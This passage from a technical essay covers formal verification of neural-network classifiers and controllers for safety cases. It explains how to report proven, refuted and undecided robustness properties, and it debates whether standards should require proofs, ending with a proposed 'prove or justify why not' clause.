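A certificate also can't show that the developer chose the right property or that the checker read the right network file. The contest doesn't yet require certificates, though Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal. So for now, a developer who wants checkable proofs can't use some of the fastest verifiers.

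## Reporting proofs, counterexamples and undecided cases

A proof covers only the inputs specified in its property, even if an independent program has checked the proof. Most readers of a safety case never open the property file. They see a sentence such as "the network is 66% robust", and its writer can easily claim more than the verifier proved.

### What a report has to contain

The CIFAR-10 classifier from the first section is one of six networks Kaulen trained for provable robustness. The table lists what an assessor needs to know about such a result, with the details Ladner and colleagues give for that classifier.

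| Item | For the CIFAR-10 classifier | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The correct label scores highest for every image in the box | Readers can't tell whether a proof might protect a wrong label |
| Inputs and how the developer chose them | All 10,000 test photographs | The developer may have picked easy ones |
| Radius | 2/255 for each value | Nobody can compare the result with the camera's noise |
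| Network version | An architecture called CNN-7; a safety case also needs a hash of the file | The proof may concern an older set of weights |
| Runtime | The software and processor that run the network in the product | Rounding may invalidate the proof |
| Verifier | α,β-CROWN with its standard configuration; a safety case also needs the exact version | Nobody can repeat the run |
| Time limit | 1,000 seconds per property; a safety case also needs the computer | "Undecided" has no clear meaning |
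| Outcomes | 6,604 proven, 2,738 refuted, 658 undecided | Readers may take undecided cases for proofs |

Software can produce much of this record automatically. *abCROWN*, a documentation page for the CTRAIN library that Kaulen used, gives the exact version of the verifier's code. The library writes a separate property file for each input and saves the results in a standard format. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Pareto-front models for Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms*, label each published network with a "config hash", which seems from its name to identify the training settings. Two training runs with the same settings can produce different weights, so a safety case needs a hash of the network file itself.

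The choice of inputs can greatly change a verifier's results. α,β-CROWN settled 95% of the 60,000 properties for Kaulen's six networks, but only 63% of the 60 that he selected from them for the contest. Of those 60, 18 had already timed out, so the 63% alone would make the verifier look much weaker than it was on the full set.

The report also has to give the denominator for each percentage. The 6,604 proofs cover 66% of all the test photographs, or 79% of those the network labels correctly, so two suppliers with the same result could report different figures.

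### Robust accuracy as a range

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test photographs for which the network gives the correct label to the photograph and to every image in the box around it. If C is the share with proofs, U is the undecided share and R is the true robust accuracy, then

C ≤ R ≤ C + U

The table applies this to Kaulen's networks. Each pair consists of a standard network and a wider version of it.

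| Network | Standard accuracy | Proven | Undecided | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, radius 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| The same, wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| The same, wider | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, radius 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
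| The same, wider | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

The ranges overlap in all three pairs, so the results don't establish which network in any pair is more robust. At 2/255, the verifier proved nearly six percentage points more of the properties for the narrower network. But if the same share of undecided properties is true for both networks, and that share is above 74%, the wider network is more robust.

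The contest results offer a little evidence about the undecided properties. For each network, they seem to run from the quickest properties to the 18 that had timed out. If so, the tools refuted three of those 18 and proved none. Vibecheck found each of the three counterexamples in less than nine seconds. This suggests that a second search with another tool is a quick way to lower the upper end of a range. The results don't show that most undecided properties are false, since a counterexample can turn up quickly while a difficult proof takes days.

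The upper end also assumes that the network correctly labels every photograph whose property is undecided. This should be true if the property requires the correct label, because a mislabelled photograph is then its own counterexample, which the verifier can find by running the network once. The assumption could be false if the property requires whatever label the network already gives. Ladner and colleagues don't specify how Kaulen's evaluation treated mislabelled photographs.

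The published figures allow a partial check of the assumption. If it is true, the proven and undecided shares together can't exceed the standard accuracy, and they don't for any of the six networks. If it is false, each range still contains the true value, but the two ranges at 2/255 might not really overlap. That would require the network to mislabel more than 857 of the wider version's 1,433 undecided photographs. Anyone with the files could find out in seconds whether the assumption is true by running each network once on its undecided photographs.

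### Pass marks

From standard accuracy to certified accuracy (the proven share), the narrower network at 2/255 drops by 17.50 percentage points and the wider one by 25.09. The wider network therefore looks much more fragile. The counts give a different impression:

| Photographs | Narrower network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled | 8,354 | 8,537 |
| – of which proven | 6,604 | 6,028 |
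| – of which refuted | 1,092 | 1,076 |
| – of which undecided | 658 | 1,433 |

The wider network labels more photographs correctly and has slightly fewer known failures. Its larger drop comes entirely from undecided cases.

If a customer required a certified accuracy of at least 65%, the narrower network would pass and the wider one would fail, although the wider one may be more robust. A developer could also meet the requirement by rewriting the network to be easier to verify, as described in the section on methods, without changing how safe the product is. Certified training makes networks easier to verify and usually more robust, but certified accuracy doesn't show how much of an improvement comes from each effect.

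A customer could argue that an undecided property provides no assurance, so a network that is easier to verify is more useful. That is a good reason to count only proofs when the safety case relies on them, but it doesn't justify presenting a ranking by certified accuracy as a ranking of robustness.

The assessor can check a robust accuracy requirement against both ends of the range. Both networks at 2/255 would pass a 60% requirement and fail a 75% one, however the undecided cases turn out. At 70%, the result for each network depends on its undecided cases, so the developer has to settle more of them or find other evidence.

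The customer should also set a minimum for standard accuracy, because a developer can often get more proofs by letting the network mislabel more inputs. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos argue in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) that results for a single training configuration can mislead because standard and certified accuracy conflict. A developer who trains 20 versions should report both accuracies for all 20, and must use the same verifier and time limit for each. Mao, Balauca and Vechev note in *CTBench* (2025) that researchers often evaluate training methods with different certification methods, which makes the training methods hard to compare.

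### Dealing with counterexamples

Of the narrower network's 2,738 refuted properties, 1,646 belong to photographs that it mislabels without any change. These are ordinary errors that testing also finds. For each of the other 1,092, the developer has to answer several questions:

- *Does the product fail on this input?* The developer can run it on the product's own hardware.
- *Could the input occur?* The verifier's box includes brightness values such as 117.4, but a camera may supply only whole numbers. The developer can round the values, keep them within the radius and run the network again. If the failure disappears, the property is undecided for whole-number images, because a different one may still fail.
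- *How harmful is the error?* A vehicle may brake just as hard for a truck as for a car, but not for a bird.
- *How rare is it?* If the network labels thousands of random neighbours correctly, sensor noise is unlikely to cause the failure. An attacker still could.

Retraining may remove the failure, but it also invalidates the existing proofs. If a retrained version left as many cases undecided as the narrower network did, those cases alone would take 7.6 days on one machine at 1,000 seconds each. The report should give the counts for the version the developer releases. It should also include every photograph from the original list, since dropping those with counterexamples would inflate the percentage of photographs with proofs.

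### Dealing with undecided cases

The contest treats timeouts, crashes and "unknown" results alike, but a developer's report should separate them because they need different remedies. More time may resolve a case that timed out, but it won't help if the verifier can't process one of the network's layers or has run out of memory.

If the verifier times out, the developer can change the order of the search. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes a method that first examines the pieces it ranks as most likely to contain a counterexample. A wrong ranking can keep the search in the wrong place, so a variant sometimes examines lower-ranked pieces too.

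The developer can also resume an unfinished run instead of starting over. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) presents a form of branch and bound that saves the unresolved pieces when time runs out and continues from them in a later run. This usually saves time, although a very large number of saved pieces can make the later run slower.

A smaller radius may also give a useful result. A proof at one radius holds at every smaller one, and a counterexample remains a counterexample at every larger one. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) uses this to narrow down the largest radius at which a property is true. If the property is undecided for a photograph at two brightness steps, for example, the verifier might prove it at one step and refute it at three. The developer can report the proof at one step, but can't claim that it covers camera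 noise of two steps.

If a long search finds no counterexample, the case is still undecided, as the hidden counterexamples of Zhou and colleagues show.

### Restrictions, monitors and tests

When a verifier splits the inputs, the pieces where it proves the property can define a safe operating range. Suppose it proves a property of a collision-avoidance network for distances from 2 to 10 kilometres but runs out of time on shorter ones. The developer can claim the property for the proven range and have another system take over below 2 kilometres. This is a serious restriction, because an aircraft needs collision avoidance most when the other aircraft is close. If the verifier splits on the network's units instead, the unresolved pieces are defined by conditions such as "unit 57 on, unit 212 off", which the developer cannot turn into an operating limit.

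A run-time monitor can enforce a limit on distance with a few lines of code. Images are harder to monitor because new photographs almost never fall inside a proven box. The product could run a verifier on each new image to check that its label is stable, but this would raise frequent alarms. Even with 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN found no proof for 1,750 of the photographs that the narrower network labels correctly, so the vehicle would need a fallback for more than one image in six.

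Otherwise, the developer has to rely on testing. If 10,000 random neighbours of an undecided photograph all get the correct label, the developer can be 95% confident that noise of that kind causes an error less than 0.03% of the time. The safety case should list this as a test result and not count it as a proof. Proofs and tests around the same photographs also share some weaknesses, such as wrong labels. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) notes that different kinds of evidence don't necessarily provide independent support.

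### What a sample supports about new inputs

The 10,000 photographs also provide statistical evidence about photographs that nobody has verified. If they are a random sample, the 95% margin of error for a share p among n photographs is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For the narrower network at 2/255, this is 0.93 percentage points at the lower end of the range and 0.87 at the upper end. Its robust accuracy on new photographs of the same kind is therefore likely between 65.1% and 73.5%. Most of this range comes from the 658 undecided cases, so the developer would learn more by settling them than by collecting another 10,000 photographs.

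The calculation fails if the new photographs come from a different source, and CIFAR-10 isn't a random sample of what a vehicle's camera sees. The calculation also averages over ten classes. Only 1,000 of the test photographs show cars, so the margin for cars alone would be about three percentage points, and the published totals don't include a separate count of proofs for those 1,000.

### A sample claim

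An engineer who wants to use the narrower network in a vehicle might write this in the safety case:

> Formal verification shows that the classifier recognises cars despite camera noise, with a robust accuracy of up to 72.62%.

This treats every undecided case as a success. It also applies an average over ten classes to cars alone and assumes without evidence that camera noise never exceeds two brightness steps.

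*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) ties the main claim about a component to a defined environment and states an assumption explicitly as part of the argument. A corrected version along those lines could read:

This safety case claims that, for 6,604 of the 10,000 photographs in list L, network N gives the correct label to every image that differs from the photograph by at most 2/255 in each value. The property is false for 2,738 photographs, including 1,646 that N mislabels without any change, and undecided for 658 after 1,000 seconds each. The safety case takes no credit for these 3,396 photographs. The evidence consists of the property files, logs and counterexamples from verifier V, with settings S on computer C. The claim assumes that V is sound (see the tool qualification report) and that rounding in the product changes none of the proven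 labels (see the numerical analysis). It does not cover photographs outside L, larger changes, or fog, blur or dirt on the lens. It is evidence about camera noise only if measurements show that the noise stays within 2/255.

The corrected claim may be too weak for the engineer's purpose. If the vehicle needs a classifier that withstands noise of up to two steps in 99% of images, these results can't show that the network meets that requirement, because its robust accuracy on the listed photographs is at most 72.62%. The engineer then has to choose a better network, show that the real noise is smaller, or add another way to detect cars.

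## Should standards require formal verification?

None of the documents described so far requires every developer of a neural network to produce a proof. The table sorts them by how strongly they call for formal methods and shows whether a developer could face an objective that no available proof can meet.

| Document | Formal methods | Objective beyond any available proof? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 Part 6 | Recommended at ASIL C and D, for conventional software | No |
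| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Anticipated for two objectives, probably with alternatives | Yes, if "the whole ODD" means every possible input |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | The subject of the standard, which is voluntary | Yes, if the domain is everything a camera might see |
| DO-333 | Optional, with conditions for applicants who choose them | No |
| UL 4600 | Left to the developer | Yes, for full coverage of operating conditions |
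| ISO 21448 | Suggested by outside researchers for some tasks | Yes, for the risk from unknown conditions |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Absent from Hawkins's list of requirements | Yes, for requirements about detecting real objects |
| ED-324/ARP6983 draft | Absent from the 2025 presentation | No, because some errors are acceptable |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Not mentioned | No, because "appropriate" robustness allows other evidence |

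Even ISO/IEC, in a standard about formal methods, writes only that a developer "can" use them to check a stability criterion.

Testing can't meet the objectives marked "yes" either, so an assessor who approves any detector has to accept an argument that the untested images resemble the tested ones. Applicants can't tell from a phrase like "covering the whole ODD" how good that argument has to be, which is the fair criticism of such wording.

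For small networks, the more convincing complaint is that standards ask too little. In the 2026 contest, verifiers settled every property of the ACAS Xu networks and of the Collins networks that estimate equipment's remaining useful life. Yet the developer of a similar network could probably satisfy EASA's objectives, or the automotive standards, without trying to prove any properties.

### The case for a requirement

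In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate that an AI system is safe, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants already do. They think tests alone can't justify enough confidence. One of them, Clark Barrett, helped develop the verifier Reluplex, so the argument has some support among people who build verifiers.

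Max Tegmark, another co-author, goes further in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. He proposes that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug with no figures on its side effects. But drug companies get those figures from clinical trials, which are statistical tests, so the comparison is a good reason to require a number from developers but not a proof.

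No aviation or automotive regulator seems to have called for a general mandate for formal verification. EASA comes closest with its objective on converting a trained network. Collins Aerospace wanted EASA to accept proofs as evidence, not to require them.

There are four main arguments for a requirement.

Formal verification finds defects that ordinary testing misses, but developers can also find counterexamples without a proof. For the CIFAR-10 classifier from the first section, ordinary testing missed failures near roughly 1,092 photographs. In the contest, SuperSimple's standard search found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN. A standard that required only a strong search would therefore catch most such defects with a fraction of the effort.

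Unlike testing, a proof shows that no counterexample remains, which matters most when someone is looking for one. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. This shows the limits of testing, but no verifier could have proved that those safeguards would hold, so requiring such a proof would have amounted to a ban.

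Dalrymple's team also compares AI with bridges. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. But structural engineers calculate loads and add safety margins without proving that a bridge will never fall. The history of bridges supports using more theory, but it supports requiring calculated error margins at least as well as it supports requiring proofs.

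Requiring formal verification could plausibly create demand that funds better tools, but the evidence is thin. Verifiers have already become much faster without any mandate. Demand might help more with work that competitions don't reward, such as writing requirements for the tool and preparing qualification evidence. A customer who needs evidence for a regulator has more reason to pay for that work than a research funder does. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) recommends copying OpenDP, an open-source project for privacy software that rigorously checks both its code and its proofs and has gained many users.

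Avionics offers a precedent for formal verification, but DO-333 doesn't require proofs, and neither does ISO 26262 for cars. A mandate for neural networks would therefore be stricter than the rules for conventional software. There is some justification for this, because reviewers can't read a network's weights and have fewer other methods to rely on.

*Verifiers can already handle small networks.* I think this is the strongest of the four arguments. ISO/IEC points out that in a system such as air traffic collision avoidance, each input has a meaning, so a developer can specify a global property by setting valid ranges for the inputs. A mandate wouldn't ensure that the developer chose enough properties, or the right ones, but neither would a mandate for tests.

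### Proofs about models of the world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and can't guarantee what happens in the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the software on the Perseverance Mars lander wouldn't fail because of certain internal bugs, but this proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software and programming.

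On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%. That improvement would be worth having, but it would be absurd to call the mission "proven safe". Dickson would probably agree, since he expects formal verification to help make cars and drones safer. He criticizes the hope that it can provide strong guarantees against major AI threats, such as a proof that a machine can't produce harmful DNA. He doesn't discuss whether a standard should require proofs about a small controller.

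Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, makes a related objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. A developer who proves that a system is safe according to a model of the world still has to convince everyone that the model is accurate. He would rather the developer spent the time working out what could go wrong. He also considers networks with a few billion parameters far too large to verify. That is a good objection to a mandate for language models, but it doesn't apply to a controller with 13,000 parameters.

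The post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* partly answers both. A model doesn't have to be exact if it errs on the safe side. An engineer relying on a limit of 50 degrees only needs to know that the temperature stays below 50. Similarly, a proof for changes of up to two brightness steps covers every pattern of camera noise within that limit, so the developer only has to show that real noise never exceeds two steps.

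This answer is much less useful for fog or unfamiliar road scenes, because nobody knows how to define a set of images that certainly includes the real ones but is small enough to verify. The objection about models is therefore weak against proofs for simple controllers but strong against proofs that a camera system recognises the world correctly.

Dickson adds that even a correct proof can't show that a given machine is the one the proof describes. The same problem arises with neural networks. Szász and colleagues showed that a proof about the ideal network may not hold for the deployed one. An assessor has to inspect the product whichever design a standards body chooses.

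### Do certificates mislead people?

Cullen and colleagues worry that certified robustness provides "more security theater than actual security". A company that believes its network is guaranteed against attack may neglect its other defences. Developers of certification methods share the concern. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) warns that robustness guarantees could give an inexperienced user of an air traffic control system a false sense of security, when the network may still behave very badly in situations absent from its training data.

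Part of Cullen's argument applies to systems that check each new input as it arrives. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a truck until a network labels it "car", and then alters it further until the network also labels all its neighbours "car". A verifier can then correctly prove that the label is stable, even though it is wrong, and the user may take the proof as a sign that nobody has tampered with the picture. This can't happen with proofs around test photographs whose correct labels the developer already knows, though people can still read too much into those proofs.

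Cullen's team responds to the argument that some protection is better than none by saying that presenting certificates as guarantees encourages complacency, but they don't measure how often this happens. No published experiment seems to have tested whether neural network certificates mislead safety assessors.

The nearest evidence is from Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*. They showed 62 people the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, along with formal rules for one team's movements. Participants had to decide whether the rules guaranteed a win, allowed a loss, or made it impossible to find any plan. An assessor does something similar when deciding whether a property is strong enough to meet a safety requirement.

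On average, the participants got 45% of the answers right. Half of the rules were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. People tended to approve rules whether or not they worked, and most missed the cases in which the team could lose. Translating the symbols into English didn't significantly improve the scores. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

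Siu's team doesn't claim the results carry over to real validation work. Most participants had no relevant training, and a real assessor has colleagues, more time and a career at stake. The experiment also concerned formal rules rather than reports of proofs. Even so, a bias towards approval would be dangerous in an assessor, and these results are a reason to test for it before making certificates compulsory.

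People can misread test results as well as proofs, so the risk of false assurance isn't a decisive argument against proofs. Someone might wrongly take a score of 84% on test photographs to mean that a car will recognise 84% of what it encounters. But the phrase "formally verified" encourages more trust than a test score does, so a mandate should at least control how developers word their claims. Siu and colleagues suggest asking people which of several specifications is valid, to counter the bias towards approving whatever they are shown. A standards body could try this with assessors, for example by mixing the developer's property with slightly altered ones that don't meet the requirement.

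### Better networks, costs and outdated rules

A mandate could also push developers towards networks that are easier to verify but less accurate. For the small digit classifier from the section on methods, training for provable robustness roughly doubled the error rate on ordinary images, even at the smallest radius. People could die if the developer of a pedestrian detector accepted a similar increase in errors to satisfy an auditor.

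Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, sees this pressure as an advantage. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, he argues that engineers don't need to verify every possible system because they can design the ones they build to be verifiable. A related proposal is to replace networks with verified software. Hatfield-Dodds replies that such software won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

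Sometimes a developer can have both. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes an arrangement in which an advanced controller runs only while a simpler, verified one could still recover from its actions. Take the car from the section on properties, which approaches a wall and can brake at 5 m/s². At 10 m/s it needs 10 metres to stop. Suppose a large, unverified network wants to hold that speed for another tenth of a second, in which the car travels 1 metre:

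- At 12 metres from the wall, the car would end up at 11 metres and could still stop. The system allows the command.
- At 10.5 metres, it would end up at 9.5 metres and could no longer stop. The system overrides the network and brakes now.

The developer has to verify the braking rule and the check, and can choose any network for the rest. But the check works only if the distance it receives is correct. If a camera network supplies that distance and fails to detect the wall, the backup fails too. So this arrangement answers the objection for control but not for perception.

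There don't seem to be any published estimates of what a mandate would cost. Specialists would probably cost more than computing time, since even the 658 undecided CIFAR-10 photographs took only about a week on one machine. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that guarantees for even simple software properties impose "a very high burden" because they take highly specialised work, but they hope AI will automate much of it. Vibecheck's quick development with an AI assistant suggests that tools may become cheaper. Dickson replies that AI has helped more with proving statements than with modelling the world and deciding what to prove. A developer under a mandate would still have to pay people for those two tasks.

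The final objection is that a standard could lock in a method too early. ISO 26262 dates from 2018 and is still current, whereas Vibecheck placed second in its first contest. A standard that named an algorithm would soon be out of date. A standards body can avoid this by requiring a sound method and letting the developer choose which one.

A good numerical requirement would be harder to write. Suppose a standard requires robustness at a radius of 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and doesn't specify how to measure distance. If 0.5 is the most that each value may change, every photograph can be turned into the same plain grey image. The network gives that image only one label, so it can't be robust around photographs with different labels, and no useful classifier could meet the requirement.

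If 0.5 is instead the Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), then a change spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 photograph can be at most

0.5/√3072 ≈ 0.009

for each value, or about 2.3 brightness steps. That may be achievable. Cullen and colleagues prove a general version of this conversion and warn that a mismatch between the certificate's distance measure and the attacker's can create unfounded confidence.

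### Five designs

The table shows how five possible rules would apply to a collision-avoidance controller like ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, and to Hawkins's stop-sign detector, which takes camera images.

| Design | Small controller | Camera-based detector |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate for all networks | Feasible | The developer has to prove something trivial, use a weaker network or give up |
| Mandate by integrity level | Feasible, and applies if failure could cause serious harm | Applies for the same reason, with the same problems as a general mandate |
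| Mandate by input dimension and architecture | Applies | Exempt, however dangerous a failure would be |
| Prove or justify why not | Missing proofs are hard to justify | Proofs about noise or modelled fog, with a justification and other evidence for the rest |
| Disclosure only | The developer can disclose that it proved nothing | Assessors can see how little the developer proved |

A mandate for all networks would work well for the controller. The verifiers refuted about a quarter of the ACAS Xu properties, and the developer would have to deal with those failures. For the detector, the mandate would likely produce a proof that covers a radius too small to matter for safety. The developer would conform to the standard, but the assessor would learn almost nothing about whether the car stops at stop signs.

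Linking the mandate to integrity levels puts the effort where failures do the most harm, and engineers already know how such levels work. But a higher level doesn't make a network easier to verify. In aviation, a mandate for levels A and B would currently apply to no networks, because EASA's guidance doesn't extend above level C.

Limiting the requirement by input dimension and architecture would make it feasible, but developers could evade it. If the limit were 20 inputs, a developer could add a few unnecessary ones to escape the requirement. Size is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. A better test, based on ISO/IEC's distinction, is whether the inputs have meanings that let the developer set sensible bounds on them. Even this test would exempt many of the networks that people have most reason to worry about.

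Disclosure is the least burdensome design and would give researchers better data on what companies can prove, but it changes little unless a customer or regulator acts on the results. Full public disclosure is also risky. Cullen and colleagues point out that certificates can help an attacker by showing where adversarial examples can't be, and a list of counterexamples would help even more. The developer should give the details to the assessor and publish only the totals.

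"Prove or justify why not" seems the best of the five. It resembles rules that automotive engineers already know from ISO 26262 and UL 4600. A clause for neural networks might read:

> The developer shall attempt to prove, with a sound method, each safety requirement that it can express as limits on a network's inputs and outputs, and shall report the proven, refuted and undecided cases. The developer shall correct each refuted case or show that the rest of the system makes it harmless. For each safety requirement without a complete proof, the developer shall explain why the proof is missing or incomplete and identify the evidence that replaces it.

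Without the rule on refuted cases, a developer could treat a known failure as just another missing proof and explain it away.

Difficulty would be a poor excuse for not verifying the controller, because an assessor can point to public results for similar networks. For the detector, the developer could explain that nobody can define every stop sign in pixels, then offer test results for detection and proofs of robustness to camera noise. If verifiers improve, some explanations that are reasonable today will stop being credible, without the standards body having to rewrite the clause.

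The main risk is that developers will copy the same explanation from one project to the next and assessors will approve it. A standards body could make this harder by requiring developers who claim that verification is infeasible to try it on a random sample of properties and report the results. It could also apply the clause only at higher integrity levels at first, to spare small companies with low-risk products and give assessors time to learn how to judge the explanations.
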